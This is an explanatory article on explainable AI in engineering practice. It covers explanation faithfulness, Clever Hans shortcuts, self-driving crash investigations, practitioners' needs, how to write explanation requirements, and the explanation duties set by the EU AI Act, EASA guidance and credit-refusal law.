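# Explainable AI in Engineering Practice: What Practitioners Need from Model Explanations

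## What a model explanation is and why engineers want one

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice, but the term XAI spread decades later from a project at DARPA, the US military's research agency, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

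The people who use explanations at work are practitioners, meaning anyone who builds, checks, runs or uses a deployed model as part of a job. An operator is a practitioner who receives a model's output while running a process or handling a case and must decide what to do about it. Martens and colleagues argue that researchers' interests have shaped the field more than the needs of applications have, so its methods often fit poorly with how people understand things and make decisions.

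### Trained models and their reasons

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, called features, into an output. A feature might be a sensor reading or a loan applicant's income. Programmers write the rules in conventional software, but in machine learning they choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a set of past examples. A large neural network may hold billions of these numbers, and no single one corresponds to a rule that anybody wrote. An engineer can therefore print out all of them and still be unable to say why the network rejected a particular weld, which is why engineers call such a model a black box.

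A very small invented model makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a plant has an alarm on a pump, with three yes/no features: high vibration (V), high temperature (T) and overdue service (S). Each counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. The model computes a risk of failure:

Risk = 0.05 + 0.20V + 0.10T + 0.05S + 0.30VT

The alarm sounds when the risk reaches 0.50. There are only eight possible cases.

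| | Neither V nor T | V only | T only | V and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service up to date | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Service overdue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The alarm sounds only when vibration and temperature are both high. Overdue service adds 0.05 and never decides the matter.

The last term of the formula counts only when V and T occur together. Because of it, high vibration adds 0.20 to the risk of a cool pump and 0.50 to the risk of a hot one, so there is no single answer to how much vibration matters. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same thing with a model that sorts iris flowers. A linear version, which adds up weighted features, relies on sepal width for every flower, while a non-linear version relies on a mix of width and length that varies from one flower to the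 next. The pump alarm has only one interaction of this kind, but a neural network with thousands of features has far too many for anyone to list.

### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The pump alarm is an interpretable model because it is simple enough for a person to read its decision logic directly. Hussain, Hussain and Hossain (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define a fully transparent model as one that a person can simulate, and anyone can simulate the pump alarm with a pencil. Some engineers choose such a model from the start. Others already have a black-box model, or want one for its accuracy, and use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training.

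As Martens and colleagues point out, using a separate algorithm to explain a model gives the engineer two systems, and the explanation algorithm can be wrong even when the model is right. Suppose an engineer can run the pump alarm but has never seen its formula. The engineer writes a procedure that starts from a healthy pump, with a risk of 0.05, and switches on one feature at a time. It calculates that vibration adds 0.20, temperature adds 0.10, and overdue service adds 0.05. Each figure is correct, but adding them to the starting risk gives 0.40, which is below the alarm threshold. The model's risk with all three present is 0.70. The procedure missed the interaction between features that set off the alarm.

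Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. In a credit-scoring example from Martens and colleagues, an unfaithful explanation cites "employment stability", a feature the model does not use. Some methods also depend on random sampling, so two runs on the same applicant can return different sets of important features.

Even a faithful explanation describes only how the model works. The reason a system refused a loan may not be the reason the applicant is a poor credit risk, because a model can predict well from features that don't cause the outcome. The pump formula adds 0.05 for overdue service, but a maintenance engineer would have to judge whether servicing the pump would make it less likely to fail.

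A local explanation accounts for one prediction ("this alarm sounded because vibration and temperature were both high"). A global explanation accounts for the model's overall behaviour, as the table of eight cases does. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision and global ones to look for bias or gain scientific understanding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although researchers used it as if it were a mathematical term, and Hussain and colleagues still treat it as a synonym for "explainability".

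### What explanations can catch

Debugging is probably the most convincing reason for an engineer to want explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a method that assigns each pixel a share of the output and displays the shares as a heatmap. On some horse pictures the heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The accuracy score could not reveal the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection. The researchers then edited pictures to check the heatmap. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

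That check confirmed what the heatmap had only suggested. In another case, a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the image. The researchers missed this when they went through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program had grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

Before release, an explanation can tell a team which extra test to run. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a factory inspection model that scores how much each product image differs from images of defect-free products and flags those with high scores. It performed well on five product types. The explanations showed that much of the score came from the actual defects, but some came from unrelated, very fine detail in the background. So the researchers replaced the routine that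 shrinks the images with a better one that smooths such detail away. Although this improved the images, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. An engineer could have run that test without the explanations, but probably would not have thought of it.

Conditions change after a model is released. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), researchers simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, training it on one year of past records and treating the next three as if they were live. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms, a fault that a careless database update might introduce. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the features, the plot for one of the rooms clearly showed where the swap began. The same plots revealed a real, previously unknown fault in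 a hospital's electronic records, and a feature for a heart-rhythm disorder that became gradually less useful as technology and staffing changed. The method relied on knowing the true duration of each procedure, which a hospital learns within hours, whereas a plant may wait months to find out whether a pump was really about to fail.

An explanation can also help a person decide whether to act on a model's output. Suppose the pump's temperature sensor sticks at "high" while the pump is only vibrating. The model returns 0.65 and the alarm sounds, though the correct figure is 0.25. An operator who sees only the alarm shuts the pump down. Knowing that the alarm depended on a high temperature would let the operator check the reading by measuring the casing temperature, if there is time. However, Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing but badly chosen explanation may lead people to follow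 a wrong output.

An on-screen explanation can't help an operator who has no time to read it. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the car alerted its backup driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

After the crash, investigators needed to know why the car had behaved as it did, and the logs allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the events almost moment by moment. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two, and then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her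 as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. Without the logs, engineers might naturally have guessed that the car had failed to see her, and they would have examined the wrong component.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is another example. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which hit the person, stopped, and then dragged them while trying to pull over. An outside engineering firm concluded that the Cruise car had detected and tracked the pedestrian accurately but had misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). So the software that handles collisions needed the repair, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes an update to it.

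Both investigations used recorded data and knowledge of the design, and neither depended on a post-hoc explanation such as a heatmap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends similar evidence for newer systems that carry out tasks on their own: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

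Companies have to fix faults whether or not they fully understand the cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how Waymo's driverless cars would stop for a school bus and then move off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said that it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that date, which led NHTSA to open a new inquiry a year later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is partly meant to find out why they continued. Waymo may have misjudged the cause, or understood it but fixed it incompletely, and the incidents alone don't show which.

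### The objection from testing

A sceptical engineer could accept all of this and still reply that bad testing should be fixed with better testing. The best version of this argument comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in prescribing such drugs by evidence that patients who take them do better. They have also been seriously misled by explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, an engineer should test a model thoroughly on the exact task it will perform, forbid other uses, and keep auditing it. Insisting on a model that people can read will lead to missed diagnoses if that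 model is less accurate.

Some critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. That may well be true, but it concerns what clinicians want and does not affect the case for testing.

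Doshi-Velez and Kim explain why testing a model may not be enough. A test compares the model's outputs with a stated goal, so it misses whatever that statement leaves out. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can measure the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason about it, but when part of the goal is missing, the resulting error has no known size. One of their examples is a clinical system optimised to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. It could pass every test of cholesterol control and still be a poor guide to treatment. Another is any complex system whose failure scenarios nobody can list in full. An explanation is one way to make such gaps visible.

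The Uber crash fits this argument, because tests drawn from a design that ignores jaywalkers will probably leave them out too. Drugs are easier to test, since trials can usually measure a few agreed outcomes. A tablet also stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas one software update can change what a model receives, as the inspection model's image-resizing routine showed.

Rare failures also require a large amount of testing. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one it had investigated, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a fleet has to drive about three times the average interval without one before its owner can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. That is 30 million to 300 million miles. A substantial change to the software arguably restarts the count.

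Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, which opened its first school-bus investigation of the company that October. This example supports the sceptic's case as much as anyone's. The duty to stop for a school bus is explicit, so no part of the goal was missing, and a team can stage the situation on a closed track.

Explanations also have a blind spot, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument does not remove. A local explanation needs a case to explain, and nobody can compute a heatmap for a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined. An explanation can help a team notice a bad reason behind a good answer, but only in a case the team already has. This is how researchers found the horse tags, but it would not have revealed a jaywalker missing from both the data and the design.

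So the objection holds in a fair number of cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves say that a system needs no explanation when its mistakes have no significant consequences, or when the problem has been studied and the system validated in real use so well that people trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Testing alone is more likely to be enough when the task is narrow, the inputs are stable and failures are frequent enough to count. An engineer can run all eight cases of the pump alarm in a minute and confirm, without any explanation, that the software computes what it should. But when the alarm sounds, the operator still has to decide whether to start with the bearings or the cooling.

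## What the people around a deployed model need to know

An explanation of the pump alarm won't help the operator decide whether to check the bearings or the cooling. "Vibration and temperature were high" is true of every alarm, so the operator learns nothing from it after the first one. To decide, the operator needs information the model doesn't use, such as which reading rose first.

A safety inspector who has never seen the formula could use the same fact. It means a pump can overheat without setting off the alarm if it isn't vibrating, so the inspector may want the plant to add a separate temperature alarm.

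Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that a system can be interpretable only to particular people, and defined six roles to help engineers identify them. Creators build or own the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles. For example, a driver using a route-planning app is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject.

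The researchers developed the six roles by discussing scenarios and reading earlier work rather than by watching people at work, and they called their model a first draft. They debated whether the executor in a hospital is the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who accepts it. Separating operators from executors is useful in a bank, where a counter employee may pass on a decision under rules that senior colleagues set. In a plant, one person usually does both jobs, so "operator" covers both from here on.

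### The questions people ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) classified the questions people ask about AI instead of the people themselves. They interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about what users of AI products want to know, starting from nine kinds of question. Three are about the model's training data, output and performance. The other six are about how the model reaches its outputs. The table applies those six to a pump with high vibration, high temperature and up-to-date service, for which the model returns a risk of 0.65.

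| Kind of question | About the pump | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide? | It sounds the alarm at a risk of 0.50, which takes high vibration and high temperature together |
| Why | Why did the alarm sound? | Both readings were high |
| Why not | Why was there no alarm yesterday, when the pump was already vibrating? | The temperature was normal, so the risk was 0.25 |
| What if | What if the service becomes overdue? | The risk rises to 0.70 and the alarm continues |
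| How to be that | What would silence the alarm? | A normal reading for either vibration or temperature |
| How to still be this | What could change without silencing it? | The service status |

"Why" questions often ranked at the top. Users tended to ask them after a surprising output, when they really wanted to know why the model had not produced the output they expected. Performance figures repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Some interviewees thought that lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy score and that the score might not match the accuracy users experienced. "What if" questions also ranked low, perhaps because few products could answer them.

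The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine kinds. Some of the rest were about how the system changes over time, or what other people's experience of it had been. All of this came from designers at a single company, speaking for users. But one interviewee, who worked on supply-chain software, explained that users need to know why a delivery will be late to choose what to do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, whereas a smaller problem may need only a quick phone call.

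### Roles, actions and deadlines

A developer asks why the model does badly on certain inputs, then changes the data, the features or the code, which can be slow. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. One data engineer said it could take "multiple days" just to see the results of a check on a large data set. Some faults were in the software around the model, so an explanation of the model alone could easily miss them.

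Developers have also been the main readers of explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) spoke to roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Explanations of single predictions went mostly to machine-learning engineers, for debugging and for checks before release. The most common kind was feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Organisations hesitated to show these scores to end users, partly because the scores often disagreed with what experts in the field believed. Such disagreement is less of a problem for developers, who can investigate a surprising score with an experiment, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tags. *How do ML practitioners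 perceive explainability?*, based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, similarly reports that they often used attribution methods to understand their own models and typically prepared something different for everyone else.

Before release, somebody other than the developer should check whether the model's reasons make sense and where it is likely to fail. This validator can approve the model, restrict its use or send it back. Hong and colleagues call such people "model breakers" and include domain experts, product managers and auditors in the group. They usually have weeks to do the review. One doctor described meeting the developers about every three weeks to comment on their models. In heavily regulated industries such as banking, some developers and auditors write a document explaining every feature before a model exists. People in several roles shared the work of explanation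 in these companies, and developers found it hard partly because they couldn't tell what their colleagues didn't know.

A validator may also have to investigate a decision months later. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the validator should then see the same explanation people saw at the time, so the system has to store its explanations or be able to recreate them. Recreating them may be difficult. In interviews by Hong and colleagues, one practitioner complained that LIME, a popular attribution method, gave very different results from run to run.

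Operators need to know whether to act on an output and what to do first, and they may have only minutes or seconds to decide. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on people and automation in factories, concludes that data scientists can interpret feature attributions but that operators on the factory floor can rarely act on them. The gap that Bhatt and colleagues described six years earlier therefore remains. In one of the survey's examples, a system that monitors workers' fatigue, an attribution method identified the rotation speed of a chest-worn motion sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the main predictors. That may help a data scientist improve the system, but a supervisor still has to decide whether the worker needs a break or a different task.

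*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which deals with autonomous systems in places such as nuclear sites, warns that too much information could delay operators' decisions at a critical moment. Sometimes ignoring the model is more useful than following it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a plant operator who deliberately ignores an alert telling her to replace a pump. She has a spare ready, so she waits to see whether the prediction comes true and learns how far to rely on the system.

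Asking people what they are curious about is a poor way to find out what they need. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. In a survey based on the IBM questions, the users were curious about nearly everything, but when asked how much effort they would make to get the answers, many said not much. All 20 wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app. When they saw a mock-up of a heatmap, many complained that it was too coarse to be informative, and one asked whether it would make anybody take a different photo. Since the explanations were mock-ups and misidentifying a bird does little harm, the study shows what people expect to do when the stakes are much lower than in a control room.

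*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers. Before the interviewers mentioned the idea, 24 of the 26 said they wanted a dialogue with the model. The same number wanted each explanation to come with a statement of its accuracy, and 21 wanted answers in real time. All 26 already used attribution methods in their work, so they knew the tools better than most operators do, and they were describing a system they had not tried. Language models have since made a conversational interface much easier to build, but a fluent answer can still misdescribe the model, so a statement of accuracy is more important now than it was in 2022.

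Managers decide whether to pay for, release or withdraw a system, usually by the next budget or release meeting. They need to know whether the organisation can defend using it. There is less evidence about managers. Bhatt and colleagues found that some executives considered explanations necessary to meet their organisation's AI principles, and that in some cases explanation had become a formality. Managers also control how much time other people have. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that when a model flags exceptional cases, as in forecasting equipment failures, the organisation must give staff enough time to consider the explanations and encourage them to do so.

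An affected person is someone whom a model-based decision is about, such as a loan applicant. An applicant who is refused asks why and what would change the decision, and can then correct a mistake, alter the application or appeal. The applicant may have weeks to do this, but often depends on what the bank's staff pass on. One data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that sales staff were often keener than customers to learn why the model had declined a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. An explanation that names the applicant's age may be faithful to the model, but neither the applicant nor the sales staff can act on it. Tomsett and colleagues note that applicants who understand the model well could game it, so the lender may also have reasons to explain less.

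### From information to action

Most of these studies record what people want or, like the questionnaire of 34 researchers and practitioners in *Position* (2026), how they describe their own projects. They seldom connect a particular piece of information to an action its reader then takes. That connection makes an explanation actionable, meaning that its reader can use it to do something useful.

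*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) catalogues such connections, based on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. Each doctor imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a patient who was also seeing other doctors, and each teacher imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. The researchers showed participants a static picture of the screen and asked them to think aloud about what they would do. They identified 12 kinds of information in the transcripts, in four groups.

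| Group | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| What the model does | How this person's data connect to the output; what different data would have led to |
| How people built it | Technical specification and performance; the builders' assumptions about its use; where the data came from and how the system uses them |
| The user's surroundings | References the user already trusts; the credentials of builders, sources and other users; other users' experiences; who else has a part in the decision |
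| Accountability | How to get help, and how quickly; consequences for the user; consequences for others, such as patients |

A post-hoc explanation method could compute the two items in the first row. Most of the others have to come from documents or people. Participants most often mentioned trusted references, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards, which they wanted to compare with the output. Information about getting help led to the most actions outside the system, and participants cared about how fast the help would come. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes, but would wait an hour or so for a financial one. A teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error.

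The catalogue connects this information to 60 actions. Thirteen take place within the system, such as correcting a patient's data, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with other knowledge. The researchers coded 2,190 mentions of mental actions, 270 of actions outside the system and 200 of actions within it. These counts come from what 14 people said about an imaginary case, so they are weak evidence of how often people would take these actions at work.

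A designer can use the catalogue to replace "explain the model" with a testable claim. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk of violence. The designer first picks a piece of information, such as a risk score, and the action it should lead to, such as workers changing their minds about which cases to investigate. The designer then checks whether they do. Suppose few workers change their minds, and they say they need to discuss the case with a colleague instead. The designer could add information about co-workers' past decisions and experience, then check whether workers consult each other more. The example builds on earlier research into a deployed system, but Mansi and colleagues did not run this test.

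If mental actions count as successes, a convincing but wrong explanation can pass the test. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, struggled to think of an action and then said, "I think I would trust the application more." Some of the pairings are also nearly circular, since a person who sees which data influenced the output will almost automatically "understand the data that influence the output". For a safety alarm, the test should probably depend on something an observer can record. The observer still has to be careful, because an operator who correctly leaves a pump running appears to have done nothing.

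Testers also need to know which part of the system users are talking about. The doctors and teachers did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the screen. If a welfare worker complains that "the AI" doesn't fit the way they work, the fault could be in any of the three.

### Writing the need down

Engineers build and test against requirements, statements of what a system must do. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) specifies that a requirement for an explanation should cover who needs it, in what context, in what form and at what level of detail, and include criteria for checking it. There is no standard way to work out these details. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites a review that identified 30 practices for developing such requirements and concluded that most proposed solutions had never been evaluated in a real project.

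Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck try established techniques on a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners first gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis. They had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and in the brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and safety, which were easier to discuss. This vagueness carried over into the later stages. When they wrote the requirements down, they were unsure how to make them measurable. When they checked the result, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanation would help anyone understand or decide.

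These are early results from one company. The eight participants were engineers and researchers, not truck drivers, which may be one reason they found it hard to say what a driver would need. But *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people who work on language software, also found no consensus on what explainability means, so the confusion about definitions is not limited to trucks.

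A requirement for an explanation can be clear enough to build and test, yet omit what the reader should be able to do with the explanation. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) gives an example for credit-card applications. It names the reader (the applicant), the minimum content (that the decision was automated, and the main data behind it) and a sample text. None of these fields covers what the applicant should be able to do after reading the text.

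Here is a complete requirement for the pump alarm that covers the case of the stuck temperature sensor on a pump that is only vibrating. The numbers are invented, and the time limit assumes the plant's engineers have established that the pump can run safely for five minutes after an alarm.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reader | The operator on shift who is responsible for the pump |
| Question | Could a wrong temperature reading have caused this alarm? |
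| Information | A message beside the alarm: "This alarm depends on the temperature reading. Measure the casing before you stop the pump." |
| Action | Measure the casing with a handheld thermometer. If it is hot, stop the pump. If it is not, leave the pump running and report the sensor |
| Time limit | The message appears within 2 seconds. The operator decides within 5 minutes, and stops the pump if there is no measurement by then |
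| Acceptance test | Ten operators each handle six simulated alarms, three with a hot pump and three with a stuck sensor. Within the time limit, they stop the pump in all 30 hot cases and leave it running in at least 27 of the 30 stuck-sensor cases. The second figure is at least ten higher than for ten other operators who see only the alarm |

The message comes from a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and it contains no scores. If the temperature reading had been normal, the alarm would not have sounded. A programmer can check separately that the message appears in exactly the two cases out of eight where the alarm sounds.

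The test includes a second group of operators because people may already measure the casing out of habit. If they do, the message makes no difference and the plant can leave it out. The test is also fairly small. Even if the 30 hot cases were independent, operators who stopped the pump in all of them could still fail to stop a hot pump up to about 10% of the time, at 95% confidence. The cases are not fully independent, because each operator handles three of them. This uncertainty may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a ruined pump. If a failure could injure someone, the plant should have the operator stop the pump first and measure afterwards.

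The vibration sensor can also stick, so it would need its own check. Choosing between the bearings and the cooling needs a separate requirement, written for the maintenance technician. By then the pump has stopped, and the technician may have an hour or more. The technician needs to know when each reading rose, and the plant would have to record those times specially because the model never uses them.

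## What law and certification require an explanation to contain

The plant could write its own requirement for the pump alarm. A lender or an aircraft maker has less choice, because a law or regulator may already specify who gets an explanation and what it has to cover. These rules state what the recipient must be able to understand or do, but they rarely name a method, so the engineer has to choose one.

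### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, recruitment tools and the safety components of some products. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Three articles deal with explanation.

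| Recipient | Information | When | What engineers need to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Article 13) | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, help with interpreting and explaining its output | With the system, as instructions for use | Outputs that a trained user can interpret, and documentation with measured performance |
| Person overseeing the system (Article 14) | Enough to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay alert to over-reliance | During use | A screen that shows these things, with controls to override the output and stop the system |
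| Affected person (Article 86) | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision | On request, after a decision with a serious adverse effect | A record of the output and of what staff did with it |

Article 13 gives providers a lot of discretion. A provider could probably comply with an interpretable model and good documentation, without computing any feature attributions.

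Article 86 puts the duty on the deployer, which may have bought the system and know little about how it works. A bank in this position needs a contract that obliges the provider to supply the information. The article also covers the decision as a whole, so if a loan officer adjusted the model's recommendation, explaining only the model's output would omit part of what the applicant is entitled to know. The right does not extend to critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its water because of a faulty pump controller could not use it.

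The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures, and the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain them.

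The delay may not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's 2025 proposal delayed only those duties and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Read literally, that would mean the right to an explanation began in August 2026, while the classification it depends on does not apply until December 2027. A lender would be unwise to assume that it can refuse every request for an explanation until then.

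The Omnibus also removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. According to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's separate law on machines. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to engage when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A pump alarm sold as a safety component of a machine would probably be in the same legal position.

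### Cockpits and control rooms

The AI Act also applies indirectly to aviation, through rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to prepare. Certifiers of conventional flight software trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that they cannot do this for a neural network, because no requirement specifies the numbers inside it. For neural networks, EASA's safeguards include explanations and controls on the training data.

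EASA's March 2024 concept paper divides explainability into two kinds according to who needs it. The first is for developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need to know in detail how the model works. For this kind, a company seeking approval should identify who needs explanations and choose suitable methods, such as heatmaps for a vision system. The system should also give a confidence level for each output and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for.

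The system should also record its operation. Recording should start no later than the system does, and investigators should be able to use the records to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find the point where communication with the crew broke down. An airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash. The investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe depended on records of this kind.

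Operational explainability is for people using the system on the job, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA sets ten objectives for it, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | What the company seeking approval should do |
|---|---|
| Need | Decide what explanation each output requires, if it bears on the user's task |
| Clarity | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form |
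| Relevance | Let the user judge from the explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| Detail | Match the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system, and let users adjust it where the system can be customised |
| Timing | Decide when explanations appear, given how urgent the situation is, and supply more on request |
| Validity | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
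| Limits | Train users to handle warnings about unfamiliar inputs or low confidence, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation during an emergency, and the system can give one afterwards. Pilots also get some of the explanation in training, since a pilot who has learned how the system works can often interpret its behaviour unaided.

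These demands grow with the system's authority. Existing rules for cockpit design are enough for a display that only improves the detection of nearby traffic, but an assistant that recommends a diversion airport has to meet additional requirements, because the pilot must decide whether to follow the recommendation.

EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not the one on validity, which is the closest of the ten to faithfulness. An engineer could therefore follow all of these suggestions and still show a pilot an explanation that is clear and timely but wrong.

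The concept paper is not binding, but EASA has been working towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules. The article also quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as calling black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

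EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds more AI techniques and covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. The proposal keeps the division between the two kinds of explainability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on its opening chapters. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards domain-specific requirements. A separate industry standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026. For now, engineers can use the 2024 objectives as a design guide, but the details will probably change.

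### Reasons for refusing credit

European loan applicants can already ask why a lender refused them, without waiting for the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The company normally has a month to respond. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so the duty to explain can fall on the scoring company.

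In February 2025, the court explained what the information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula is not enough, even if it represents the model exactly, and neither is describing every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

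A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrecy. It must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In practice, the company needs to keep the inputs and model version used for each decision and be able to rerun the model with altered inputs.

The US rule is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot simply say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender must name the real reason, such as the age of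 a car, even when the applicant may not see its relevance. But the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant, so the reasons must be faithful to the decision but need not show the applicant what to change.

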